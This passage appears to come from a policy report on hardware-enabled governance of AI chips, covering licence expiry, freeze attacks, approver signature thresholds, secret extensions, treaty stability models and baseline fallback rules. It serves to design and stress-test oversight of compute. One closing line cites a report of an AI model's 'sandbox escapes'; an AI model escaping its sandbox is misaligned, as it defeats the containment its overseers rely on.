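| Battery-backed clock | Calendar time | Keeps running | The owner may slow the clock, and the battery may fail |
| Cycle counter | Clock cycles | Stops | The owner can save up time |
| Work allowance | Operations, data moved or energy | Stops | The owner can save up work, and the meter may miss some of it |

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. O'Gara and colleagues list measures that would allow more selective work allowances, such as arithmetic operations, memory transfers and traffic between chips. For example, a licence could limit traffic between chips to restrict large training runs but not work on a single machine. Modern chips already count many of these things for debugging, but users can reset the counters, so a licensing scheme would need more secure ones.

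To see what an idle chip can save, suppose ruleset 1 lapses after 90 days' worth of cycles at 1.7 GHz:

90 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.7 × 10⁹ cycles per second ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ cycles

A chip in constant use reaches this total in 90 days, while one that is off half the time takes 180 days. If the counter keeps its value without power, a chip stored for two years still has its full 90 days of use.

A state could exploit this by setting aside 10,000 chips under ruleset 1, which has a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. It could switch them on years after everyone else had moved to ruleset 2, which has a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, together they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before they lapsed, enough for a training run three times the new limit.

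Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a way to catch this. A clock that tracks real time would prevent it, since the licence would expire even while the chips were in storage, but the clock needs power throughout shipping and storage. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside the tamper-protected enclosure, and warn that owners might try to slow the clock by changing the temperature or the power supply. If the battery died, the chip would be unable to determine how much time had passed. Treating the licence as expired would be the secure choice, but it would penalize an honest owner whose chips had spent too long in a warehouse.

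A licence can also combine a compute budget with an expiry, as in *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents*. An owner who leaves the chip idle loses the unused budget when the licence expires.

### Choosing a lifetime

An owner can ignore a new ruleset for up to one full lifetime, but if owners' expiry dates are spread evenly, the average delay is half that. The treaty volume suggests a lifetime of about one month for the first firmware versions, so that approvers can fix bugs quickly, and a longer one once the firmware is stable. Approvers might need to shorten the lifetime again if AI started to advance much faster.

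Short licence lifetimes mean more work and more risk of interruption. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 400,000 chip-specific licences a year if each lasted 90 days, and 36.5 million if each lasted a day. Software could handle most of that work, but a broken connection could stop the whole site. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends that licences last long enough for communication to be restored, perhaps several days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

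The lifetime also determines how much notice owners get of a hostile decision. If the current ruleset has 90 days left, a company that objects to the next one has time to negotiate, go to court or move its work elsewhere, but it has almost no time if only one day is left. Because each ruleset sets its own lifetime, the approvers could sign an otherwise harmless update that cuts the lifetime to a day, then impose harsh rules. A minimum lifetime in code that no update can change would prevent this, but it would also delay the response to a real emergency.

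Renewing licences is awkward at air-gapped sites, although *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that staff could bring in new ones by hand. Petrie and Aarne suggest making frequent renewals practical with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. For example, an optical fibre could have a transmitter outside the site and only a receiver inside. Licences could then flow in constantly, and nothing could leak out by the same route.

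A one-way link suits expiring rulesets and licences for chips whose IDs the authority already knows, but not the main embedded off-switch design, where each licence is issued in response to a nonce sent by the chip. One of Petrie's variants might work over a one-way link because its blocks build each nonce from a fixed ID and a count of past licences, so the authority could in principle work out the next nonce without receiving anything from the chip. Each licence permanently uses up one bit of memory in every block, or about 2,000 bits for five years of daily licences. If the authority required usage reports, the site would need another way to send them.

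### Delayed installation and freeze attacks

Rollback protection does not stop a state from delaying the installation of ruleset 2. Expiry limits the delay, but even a few months can be long enough for large training runs. Suppose B and C install ruleset 2 at once, while A can keep using ruleset 1 for another 80 days. At the speed assumed above, 100,000 of A's chips could complete two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, each ten times the size that ruleset 2 allows B and C.

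A common expiry date would remove most of this advantage. If ruleset 1 lapsed everywhere on 31 March, the approvers could sign ruleset 2 in advance to take effect that day. This needs a real clock on every chip. With a countdown that starts at installation, an owner could also reinstall ruleset 1 every few weeks to restart the countdown, if the chip rejects only older versions. Petrie's licences avoid this because each new licence ID must be higher than the last.

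Software distributors have dealt with a similar problem for years. The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used open specification for protecting software updates, describes a freeze attack, in which someone who controls the connection keeps sending a device the same old files so that it can't detect newer ones. A device can detect a rollback by comparing version numbers, but this check doesn't catch a freeze because the files it receives are never older than those it already has.

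TUF puts an expiry date in every metadata file, the signed files that describe the current software. One of them, the timestamp file, mainly shows that the rest are up to date. The distributor often signs a new one and sets it to expire soon. If a device receives only an expired timestamp file, it abandons the update and reports a possible freeze attack.

Petrie and Aarne's combination of licences and rulesets has a similar structure. A short-lived licence with a minimum version number shows what is current, as the timestamp file does, so the ruleset itself can last longer. TUF also uses separate keys for separate jobs. A thief who stole only the timestamp key could hide new software but could not sign malicious software. If a chip kept its licence and ruleset keys separate, a stolen licence key could keep old rules in force but could not create new ones. (How many approvers must sign a renewal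 is a separate choice.)

TUF protects users who want up-to-date software against attackers on the network, but the owner of a governed chip may be the one blocking updates. When TUF's metadata expires, the software already on the device keeps running. A governed chip has to restrict the work itself, because a warning would be useless against an owner who is blocking updates. TUF also relies on the device's ordinary clock, which an owner can usually change. Experience with TUF therefore supports the reasoning behind expiry but provides little evidence that a chip can enforce expiry against its owner.

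### Binding commitments

The binding commitments that owners make about their own chips also expire, but their expiry lifts a restriction instead of ending a permission. An outside authority therefore cannot disable a chip by withholding a signature.

This reverses the owner's incentive to cheat on time. An owner with an expiring licence wants the clock to run slowly, while one who regrets a commitment wants it to run fast. A cycle counter is safer for commitments in one respect, because leaving the chip idle only prolongs the commitment, but running the chip faster would shorten it. At 2.0 GHz instead of 1.7 GHz, a chip would complete 90 days' worth of cycles in about 76 days. If a clock's battery failed, the secure choice would be to treat a commitment as still in force but a licence as expired.

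The commitment also has to survive updates. If the owner or anyone else could install firmware that deleted it, other states would have little reason to trust it. But if the chip refused all updates during the term, nobody could fix a security flaw until the term ended. A short term reduces that risk but gives other states less warning that a commitment will lapse. Two rivals who renewed 90-day commitments every 60 days would each have 30 days' notice if the other stopped.

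The treaty volume argues that such commitments have limited value when they cover only some of an owner's chips, because an owner willing to break the rules openly could move the work to ungoverned hardware. It says that using the same chips to stop the weights of powerful models from being moved to unapproved devices is more promising.

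## Signature thresholds for changing, extending and blocking rules

If rulesets expire, approvers can stop every governed chip by refusing to sign anything. The number of approvers needed to do this depends on how many signatures the chips require to adopt new rules and to extend old ones.

### The basic configuration

The three-approver example follows the basic configuration in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In that configuration, all the approvers must sign a change to the rules, and each ruleset has a limited lifetime. If the approvers can't agree on a successor, the appendix also allows some fraction of them, such as a majority, to extend the current ruleset's lifetime.

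Extensions are meant to prevent hold-up, in which one party to a joint arrangement threatens to block it unless the others make concessions. In the three-approver example, A could refuse to sign any successor to ruleset 1 until B and C gave it something unrelated to AI safety. A's own chips would lock down too, so B and C might not believe the threat. They would have to take it more seriously if A had secretly freed its chips from the restrictions.

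If B and C could extend ruleset 1 without A, their chips would keep running. But ruleset 1 would still bind B and C and not A. A could also veto both a patch for the flaw it had found and a looser ruleset that would let the others catch up. The treaty volume warns that even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make enforced rulesets unacceptable to many key states.

The European Union's sanctions against Russia are a recent example of hold-up at a renewal deadline. Member states used to renew them unanimously every six months, which gave critical governments a chance to blackmail the others, according to ntv's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026). In June 2026, after a change of government in Hungary, the EU extended sanctions for twelve months for the first time. Sanctions listings came up for a six-month renewal in September, and Euronews' *French-Slovak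 veto deepens EU deadlock on Russia sanctions renewal* (2026) reported that two countries were blocking it. Envoys postponed the expiry date by seven days, to 22 September, to allow more time for debate, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026). The renewal then passed at the last minute because one country abstained. According to the headline of taz's *Streit um EU-Sanktionen* (2026), the concession involved two Russian oligarchs.

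Two differences matter for chips. Restrictions end when sanctions lapse, but chips stop when their ruleset lapses, so an approver that refuses to extend the rules normally hurts itself too. A chip also counts only signatures, so an abstention would block a decision that requires unanimity, just as an objection would.

### Coalition sizes

Let *n* be the number of approvers, *u* the number who must sign a change to the rules, and *e* the number who must sign an extension. Assume *e* is no larger than *u*.

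- **Blocking a change takes n − u + 1 approvers.** If *b* approvers refuse, *n* − *b* remain. The change fails only if that is at most *u* − 1, so *b* must be at least *n* − *u* + 1.
- **Blocking an extension takes n − e + 1 approvers**, by the same argument. A group this large can also block any change, so it can lock down every chip.
- **A secret extension takes e approvers.** They sign it without telling the others.
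- **At least u + e − n approvers must sign both a change and a conflicting extension.** The two documents carry *u* + *e* signatures between them, but there are only *n* approvers, so the excess must come from approvers who signed twice.

The treaty volume says that *n* − *k* votes are enough to block new rules when *k* of *n* votes can pass them. That is one too few, because if *n* − *k* voters refuse, the other *k* can still pass the rule.

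| Configuration | Block a change | Block an extension | Sign a secret extension | Must sign both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 3, *u* = 3, *e* = 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| *n* = 3, *u* = 3, *e* = 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *n* = 5, *u* = 4, *e* = 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With three approvers and *e* = 1, hold-up by lockdown is almost impossible because any one approver can keep the chips running. However, A could keep extending ruleset 1 and veto every successor, so the rules would never change or lapse, even if B and C wanted them to. The chips could limit the number of extensions, but after the last one, the approvers would again face a deadline and A would regain its leverage.

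With *e* = 2, A alone can't extend ruleset 1, but any two approvers can shut down the third's chips along with their own. The treaty volume points out that the two could use this power to make demands of the third.

In the five-approver case, suppose A, B, C and D sign ruleset 2 and E opposes it. E can sign an extension of ruleset 1 without contradicting itself, but the extension needs two more signatures, which must come from approvers who signed ruleset 2.

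A secret extension takes *e* of the *n* approvers, and a lockdown takes *n* − *e* + 1. Raising *e* by one therefore makes a secret extension harder by one approver and a lockdown easier by one. If *n* is odd, setting *e* to a bare majority makes the two equally hard. With only three approvers, no choice of *e* makes both hard.

### Secret extensions

Suppose A, B and C all sign ruleset 2, with its lower cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. If *e* = 1, A can also secretly sign an extension of ruleset 1 and install it only in certain data centers. The chips there can't detect that ruleset 2 exists, and rollback protection doesn't help because they never installed anything newer than ruleset 1. An owner who merely delays an update can keep using ruleset 1 only until it expires, but A could keep renewing its extension for years.

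The treaty volume suggests three remedies, which approvers could combine. The simplest is to raise *e*, though this worsens the hold-up problem described above. This remedy works better with more approvers. With nine approvers and *e* = 5, a secret extension and a lockdown would each require five of them, and a conspiracy of five states is harder to hide than one of two.

Another remedy is remote attestation, in which chips would prove to the other approvers that they had installed ruleset 2. Rollback protection would then stop them from returning to ruleset 1. Attestation covers every chip whose location is known, but not chips that A falsely reports as lost. Secret extensions would make those chips more useful, because they would no longer stop when ruleset 1 lapsed. At the speed assumed in the last section, 10,000 of them could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times what ruleset 2 allows,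 in about 290 days.

The third remedy is to make conflicting signatures impossible. Each approver would keep its private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number or date everything it signed and refuse to sign anything that conflicted with its record. The treaty volume leaves the details to further research.

Computer scientists have spent decades studying a similar problem called equivocation, which means making conflicting statements to different parties. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) explains how systems handle it using small trusted components with counters. Some systems only detect equivocation, by numbering each statement so that a conflict shows up when someone compares them. A cheater can avoid detection by withholding the conflicting statement, as A would do with a secret extension. Other systems prevent equivocation by attaching each number to at most one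 statement, and approvers would need something like this.

The overlap formula determines how much protection the signing devices give. If *u* + *e* is greater than *n* and every device refuses to sign both a change and a conflicting extension, the two documents cannot both get enough signatures. For both to get enough, at least *u* + *e* − *n* approvers would have to bypass their devices. That is one approver in the first row of the table and two in the others. With *n* = 5, *u* = 3 and *e* = 2, the devices would not prevent this, because three approvers could sign the change and the other two the extension.

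It is hard to define what counts as a conflict. If a device could sign only one ruleset for any given week, approvers who had signed ruleset 1 for the next three months and then found a serious bug could not sign a patch until the three months were over. A looser rule would let a device sign newer rulesets at any time but never return to an older one. A could get around that rule by signing a two-year extension of ruleset 1 the day before signing ruleset 2. To prevent this, the device would need a trustworthy clock and a limit on how far ahead an extension could run. A one-week limit, like the EU's stopgap in September, would leave A little to gain.

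These devices also protect a key only if no copy exists elsewhere. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, computers called validators sign votes, and a validator that signs two conflicting votes loses part of its deposit. In September 2025, Ethereum penalized 39 validators at once. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) traces the incident to Ankr, the company that owned the validators, which mistakenly left the same keys active in two separate systems during maintenance. SSV's software had safeguards against double signing, but they could not detect what the other system signed.

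Ankr made a mistake, but a state might deliberately copy its key before loading it into the device. To prevent this, the approvers would have to generate each key inside its device, in front of observers from the other states. But a key with no copies is easy to lose, and under a unanimity rule, losing one key would permanently block every change to the rules.

### Evidence of double signing

Approvers might also deter secret extensions by making them provable. Tendermint, a protocol that many blockchains use to agree on the next block of transactions, does this for conflicting votes. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026) explains that a block needs votes from validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power. If two different blocks both get that much support in the same round, validators with more than a third of the voting power must have voted for both. Their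 signatures prove this to anyone, and those validators lose part of their deposits.

Flexible chips could support the same kind of proof, because each approver signs separately. Some systems instead combine signatures into a single threshold signature to save work, but this hides who signed, as Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi note.

Even with separate signatures, some misconduct is hard to prove. A Tendermint validator breaks the rules if it switches its support to another block in a later round without good reason. Its signatures alone don't show whether it had a good reason, so the protocol doesn't punish it. An approver could exploit a similar ambiguity. It is allowed to sign an extension during a deadlock and then ruleset 2 after the deadlock ends, but signing them in the opposite order is cheating. The two signatures would look the same in either case unless they carried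 reliable dates.

A bigger obstacle is that someone first has to find the secret extension. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes that many independent witnesses check and sign each new entry in a public log. With more than 3,000 witnesses, a group of up to 1,000 could not show different versions of the log to different people. If chips accepted only extensions that enough witnesses had signed, A could hardly keep one secret. But this would add another signature threshold, and a large enough group of witnesses could block a legitimate extension by refusing to sign it.

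### Vetoes and supermajorities

A veto protects each approver from a coalition of the others, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules can become. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one will be very tolerant of risk, and it slows negotiations. The treaty volume therefore assumes a small group of major states or blocs. Smaller states could share one seat as an approver, which would give them a reason to cooperate.

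If loosening the rules requires unanimous approval, the most cautious approver decides whether it happens. If extending an expiring ruleset also requires unanimity, that approver can stop everything by refusing to sign.

The treaty volume sets out a case for accepting a veto over the whole industry, on the grounds that AI development could affect everyone's survival and should need the consent of all major stakeholders. The threat of a shutdown might also help a weaker party secure a fair share of the benefits or stricter safety rules. Such a veto is more practical if research chips and deployment chips follow different rules. A deadlock could then halt the development of new models while hospitals and power grids kept using existing ones, perhaps under a baseline ruleset that forbids research.

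The main alternative is to let a majority or supermajority change the rules. States could have different numbers of votes, and even large companies might bargain for some. Major states would probably still insist on enough votes for a veto, which would require a high enough threshold. With 100 votes and a threshold of 67, a state needs 34 votes to block a change, so at most two states can each have a veto. For three states to have one, the threshold must be at least 68, and for five it must be at least 81.

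The treaty volume also offers a reason to deny individual states a veto. Without vetoes, the other states could restrain one that was gaining too much power. States might agree to this early on, while none of them knew which state would need restraining.

Choosing between the two systems is difficult because a chip can't distinguish a state that blocks a change to protect itself from one that blocks it to cheat. If four of five approvers can change the rules, a state that has secretly freed its own chips from the rules can't block a patch by itself, but neither can a state block an abusive rule that the other four want to use to cripple it. Lower thresholds for security patches would help little, because a coalition could disguise other changes as patches.

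### A simple model of stability

Critics of AI agreements argue that states would not stick to them, because whoever broke away first could win the race. Another appendix to the treaty volume tests this with a model of two rival states. Cooperation is worth 1 to each of them. A state that wins the race without a catastrophe gets U(W). Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. Neither state gains by defecting if

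U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The main example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The limit on P(W|D) is then 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a state would defect only if it put its chance of winning above that. The P(doom) figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. The treaty volume argues that the risk would be higher without international coordination.

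The value of U(W) is much less certain, and the result depends heavily on it. The treaty volume estimates that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. The limit on P(W|D) falls to 0.56 if U(W) is 2 and to 0.37 if it is 3. At 3, a state with only a 50% chance of winning would still defect.

The appendix gives an incorrect general rule that cooperation is stable whatever the value of P(W|D) if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). In the best case for a defector, P(W|D) is 1 and the inequality becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so P(doom) must be greater than 1 − 1/U(W). The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, a risk above 33% is enough, not 67% as in the printed rule. When U(W) is 4, the risk must be above 75%, but under the printed rule an agreement would count as stable at 26%. The mistake doesn't affect the limit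 of 0.74, which comes from the original inequality.

The model also covers the decision to join. The treaty volume says that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join under plausible assumptions. With U(W) at 1.5, that requires P(doom) to be above about 17%, so the leader in the main example would stay out. Its rival could persuade the leader to join by offering concessions that make the agreement worth slightly more to it than racing, which is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08.

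### Enforced rules and verification

The treaty volume tentatively concludes that rules enforced by chips would make an agreement less stable than verification alone, even though states couldn't simply walk away. Under a verification agreement, a state that catches its rival cheating can start racing immediately, so P(W|D) stays close to 0.5. Under enforced rules, the honest state's chips are still restricted. It may need a long time to free them, while the cheater, who prepared in secret, builds a lead.

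That lead depends on the method of cheating and would be largest if a firmware flaw freed many chips at once. Suppose P(W|D) is 0.6 with verification and 0.85 with enforced rules. In the main example, defecting would then be worth 0.81 under verification and 1.15 under enforced rules, so only the verification agreement would hold.

The signature threshold affects how quickly honest states could respond to cheating. If four of five approvers could sign an emergency ruleset lifting the restrictions, the honest states could respond almost as quickly as under verification. But if all five had to sign, the cheater could block the ruleset by refusing.

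Enforced rules work better than verification agreements if a brief violation could be decisive, because a response would come too late. With near-real-time verification, the violation would have to succeed within hours, which the treaty volume described in April 2025 as not particularly plausible. Verification agreements may also end more violently, because both sides have many unrestricted chips that they could immediately redirect to dangerous work. In the model, this extra danger raises P(doom), which makes defection less attractive. An agreement can therefore count as more stable partly because its collapse would be worse.

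### What the model leaves out

The treaty volume acknowledges that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the limit on P(W|D) in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.70. But a catastrophe might be much worse than losing. If losing were worth 0 and a catastrophe −1, the limit would rise to 0.81.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include such costs in their model and let the two states differ in ability. If the cost of catastrophe is high enough, pausing is rational for both. But in some cases the leader prefers to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing, which can't happen in a model where the states are identical.

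This analysis also treats P(W|D) as fixed over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding computing power. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond. More intensive monitoring can compensate, but each country will pay for it only up to what it gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes cooperation unsustainable from the start. These durations depend on invented payoffs, but the mechanism suggests that P(W|D) would rise during a long agreement.

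Good verification could provoke a crisis late in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state that sees its rival is about to deploy a decisive system might rush to deploy an unsafe one first. It proposes sharing the winner's prize, which would lower U(W).

Finally, parties in the model can only cooperate or defect, so it doesn't cover hold-up, such as when an approver refuses to renew a ruleset. Refusing breaks no rule and requires no secret data center. Its rivals' attestations and inspections would find nothing wrong, but the rivals' chips would still lock down when the ruleset lapsed.

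## Proposed fallback rules when a policy lapses

Refusing to renew a ruleset gives an approver leverage only if the chip owners lose something when it lapses. How much they lose depends on how the designers make a chip behave after its ruleset expires.

### What a chip could do at expiry

Suppose ruleset 1 in the three-approver example reaches the end of its three months, and A, B and C have signed neither a successor nor an extension. The guarantee processor could do one of four things:

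- **Lock down.** The chip stops computing until the owner installs a valid ruleset.
- **Slow down.** The chip still runs whatever ruleset 1 permitted, but at a fraction of its normal speed.
- **Keep the last rules.** The chip stays under ruleset 1 indefinitely.
- **Revert to a baseline ruleset.** The chip switches to permanent rules that always allow some computation, whatever later updates say.

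Keeping the last rules in force protects owners best, but it makes every update voluntary, because an owner who ignores ruleset 2 loses nothing. Slowing expired chips affects owners unevenly. If expired chips ran at a tenth of their normal speed, an owner with 100,000 would still have the power of 10,000 normal chips, enough to train a large model within a year, while a company with 50 would have the equivalent of five.

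Lockdown follows fail-safe defaults, a principle taught in computer security since the 1970s, which holds that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to detect. A legitimate user who is wrongly refused will complain and someone will fix the fault, but an intruder who is wrongly admitted keeps quiet, and normal use may never reveal the problem. Likewise, an owner whose governed chip wrongly locks down will report it within hours, while one whose chip wrongly keeps running has an incentive to stay silent.

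Denying by default therefore serves the approvers' aims, but it harms the owner whether the signature is missing because of a deadlocked negotiation, a lost key, a broken connection or a deliberate refusal. Security engineers treat denial of use as a form of attack, alongside stealing and altering data. Under lockdown, the approvers, or anyone who can stop them from signing, can deny use to every owner at once.

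### From a right to roll back to a "bill of rights"

In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues proposed that chips should always accept a return to a minimal ruleset, such as one that only limited the size of clusters. They listed this among several protections against government overreach, along with legal or even constitutional limits on the rules governments could impose through the chips.

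The 2025 reports present the baseline mainly as the fallback when a ruleset expires or an authority declines to renew a licence. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee that some forms of computation are always allowed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that no authority could then censor small models everywhere.

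The change in trigger matters if a bad ruleset gets onto a chip. Suppose a thief with stolen keys signs a ruleset that permits almost nothing and lasts 50 years, and disguises it as a routine patch. Under the 2024 proposal, an owner who installed it could switch to the baseline the same day, but if the baseline took over only at expiry, the owner would have to wait 50 years. Permanent code could prevent such a long wait by capping the lifetime of any ruleset. The drawback of the 2024 proposal is that owners could also leave the current rules whenever they liked.

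### Small, weakly connected clusters

The first form of baseline allows any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous. A chip cannot see the whole data center, so it has to establish the size of its cluster by exchanging messages with other chips. The interim report and Petrie and Aarne between them describe how this could work:

1. By default, each chip exchanges data with other chips only at very low speed, which makes it hard to use for jobs that don't fit on one chip.
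2. The owner names a set of chips that should form a cluster. The chips confirm that they all have the same list of members and that their combined speed is below the limit.
3. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key, encrypts it with the other members' public keys and sends it to them. Only members can then read the fast traffic inside the cluster.
4. Traffic with the outside stays slow. The limit could apply to an average over several days, so that owners could load a dataset quickly at the start of a job and collect the results at the end. Backups that only the same cluster can decrypt would be exempt.

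For step 3, a chip needs the other members' public keys. Petrie and Aarne say it could either ask an external governance system, which would also approve the connection, or look them up in a table stored on the device. A baseline would need the local table, because relying on an external system that could refuse approval would restore the power the baseline is supposed to remove.

The rule limits the size of a single job but not the total amount of work. With a limit of eight chips, an owner of 100,000 could split them into 12,500 clusters and run a separate copy of a model on each. The slow outside link would hardly matter for text, because at an average of one megabyte per second and roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), each cluster could send 250,000 tokens per second, far more than it could generate. Such a baseline would protect most companies that serve existing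 models to customers, but it would not let an authority stop the mass use of a model that fitted on eight chips and turned out to be dangerous.

Training is harder to split up, but not impossible. Petrie and colleagues discuss mixture-of-experts systems, in which several neural networks each handle some of the inputs. If the experts need little contact with one another, an owner could train each one on its own small cluster, and no chip could detect that they were parts of the same system. The interim report expects smaller experts to perform worse and suggests adjusting size limits to account for such splitting. Approvers could make that change to an ordinary ruleset but not to a permanent one.

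### Irrevocably approved workloads

The other form of baseline allows specific workloads at any scale. Authorities would sign a workload as safe, such as running one named model with certain safeguards, and every chip would accept it from then on. Common scientific simulations could also qualify.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that if authorities approved most popular models, chips that serve models could normally run without an operating licence. Only owners who wanted to develop new models would have to apply for one. Refusing to renew licences would then interrupt research but leave existing services running.

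The list of approvals works like a loosening-only ratchet, since authorities can add to it but never remove anything. If users found a way around an approved model's safeguards, the developer could release a corrected version, but the chips would still accept the old one. The list also protects owners less as the approved models age. Five years after the last approval, owners would still have the right to run five-year-old models, but these might be worth little if competitors had newer ones.

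Someone also has to decide who may sign approvals. A state that could approve workloads for itself could exempt its own projects from the international rules. Requiring all three approvers to sign would let any one of them block new approvals and allow the baseline to become outdated.

### How much a refusal would still gain

Suppose a chip earns its owner *v* under the current ruleset and *b* under the baseline. If the chip locks down when its policy lapses, a refusal to renew costs the owner *v*, so an authority could demand concessions worth up to *v*. If the chip falls back to the baseline instead, the refusal costs only *v* − *b*.

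Suppose A will not sign a successor to ruleset 1 unless B and C make a trade concession. A cloud company in B's territory earns 90% of its revenue from models that the baseline allows and 10% from large training runs, which it forbids. Under lockdown the company would lose all its revenue after three months and would press its government to give in. Under the baseline it would lose only the 10%. An AI developer that uses 70% of its chips for large runs would still be in serious trouble under the baseline.

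The baseline helps less if A wants to win a race. If A had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips, its refusal would leave B and C running existing models on small clusters while A trained new ones without limits. *International Security Applications* acknowledges that major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

It does argue that a generous enough baseline could simplify the voting rules. Expiry would no longer be catastrophic, so the approvers might not need a separate power to extend old rulesets. Dropping that power would also remove the risk of secret extensions. States might also accept majority voting, because an outvoted state could let its chips fall back to the baseline instead of installing rules it opposed.

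But any owner can let a ruleset lapse, including the owners the rules are meant to restrain. If A, B and C found that some kind of work on small clusters was dangerous and banned it in ruleset 2, owners who wanted to continue could let ruleset 1 lapse and carry on under the baseline. A new ruleset therefore can't stop owners from doing anything on those chips that the baseline permits.

### Choosing the level

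Petrie and Aarne write that a baseline set too high would limit what the approvers could govern, and one set too low would be almost the same as having none.

The interim report offers two ways to choose a limit on cluster size. One is to set the limit low enough that nobody could feasibly complete a training run of the size approvers consider dangerous, even by combining many small clusters. The table applies a simplified version of this method to one cluster at a time, taking 10²⁵ FLOP as the dangerous size. It assumes, as before, that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The last column also assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year.

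| Largest cluster allowed | FLOP in one year | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | When one year's work could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips | 1.0 × 10²³ | 99 years | After 6.6 years |
| 256 chips | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 years | After 1.6 years |
| 8,000 chips | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 36 days | Immediately |

A limit of 8,000 chips would make ruleset 2 pointless, since any owner could let its rules lapse and exceed the new cap in just over a month. A limit of 256 chips seems safe initially but might not stay safe for two years. A limit of eight would stay safe for longer and still let owners run many existing models, but it would be almost useless to a laboratory that trains large ones.

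The interim report's other method compares the limit with the ungoverned chips already in circulation. Forbidding a cluster of governed chips achieves little if anyone can build one of the same size from ungoverned chips. This argument is good in the early years, when ungoverned chips are plentiful, but as they wear out, the permanent exemption could become the easiest way to do forbidden work.

Designers could make the permanent limit shrink on a fixed schedule, for example by halving the permitted cluster size every year. Owners would know the schedule when they bought the chips, and no authority could speed it up. But the designers would have to guess the rate of algorithmic progress years in advance, and they could not correct a wrong guess later.

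### Repairs that owners can refuse

The most serious objection is that nobody could fix a mistake in the baseline without the owners' cooperation. Changes require their consent because approvers could otherwise replace the baseline with one that permits nothing.

Suppose the permanent code allows clusters of up to 256 chips but fails to wipe a chip's memory when the chip moves to a different cluster. An owner with 10,000 chips could train on many small clusters during the day, regroup the chips every night, and let each chip carry tens of gigabytes of results to its new cluster. The chips would then work as one large, slow cluster. The approvers could publish a fix, but the owners using the loophole would be the least likely to install it.

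The flaw would also weaken every later ruleset, because even if approvers kept the main firmware free of flaws, any owner could let it lapse so that the chip falls back to the faulty baseline.

Bugs that hurt owners are easier to deal with because owners would want the repair. A voluntary update would be enough for a flaw that let outsiders crash the chips or steal a company's models. Approvers could also put pressure on reluctant owners by having up-to-date chips refuse to work with theirs or by asking for signed proof of the version installed. These measures would work best on owners who wanted to remain in good standing, and would do little about a state with a hidden data center.

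A low baseline reduces some of these risks because it leaves more room for error about algorithmic progress and can be simpler to enforce. In the simplest case, the chip would turn off its fast links and work alone, with no membership lists or shared keys to get wrong. But if a bug let owners bypass enforcement altogether, they would get the chip's full power, however low the baseline was.

*International Security Applications* concludes that a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology, and that designers could perhaps add it later. Waiting makes engineering sense because designers would learn from several years of ordinary updates before making anything permanent, but it is bad for owners. The first chips would have the least mature firmware and perhaps the shortest lifetimes, and they could only lock down at expiry. By the time a baseline became practical,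 the approvers would already have full control and less reason to give any of it up.

### How long a permanent fallback could stay sound

A permanent baseline has to withstand every tool invented during the life of the chip, and those tools improved sharply in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed details of Claude Mythos, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) notes that many companies take weeks or months to patch a disclosed flaw. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic released a successor, which the company said was even better at finding flaws.

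The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that a tool from the security company Chainguard, using Mythos, confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project in six hours. Most of them let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in. This is a vendor's result for a single project, so it doesn't show a typical rate.

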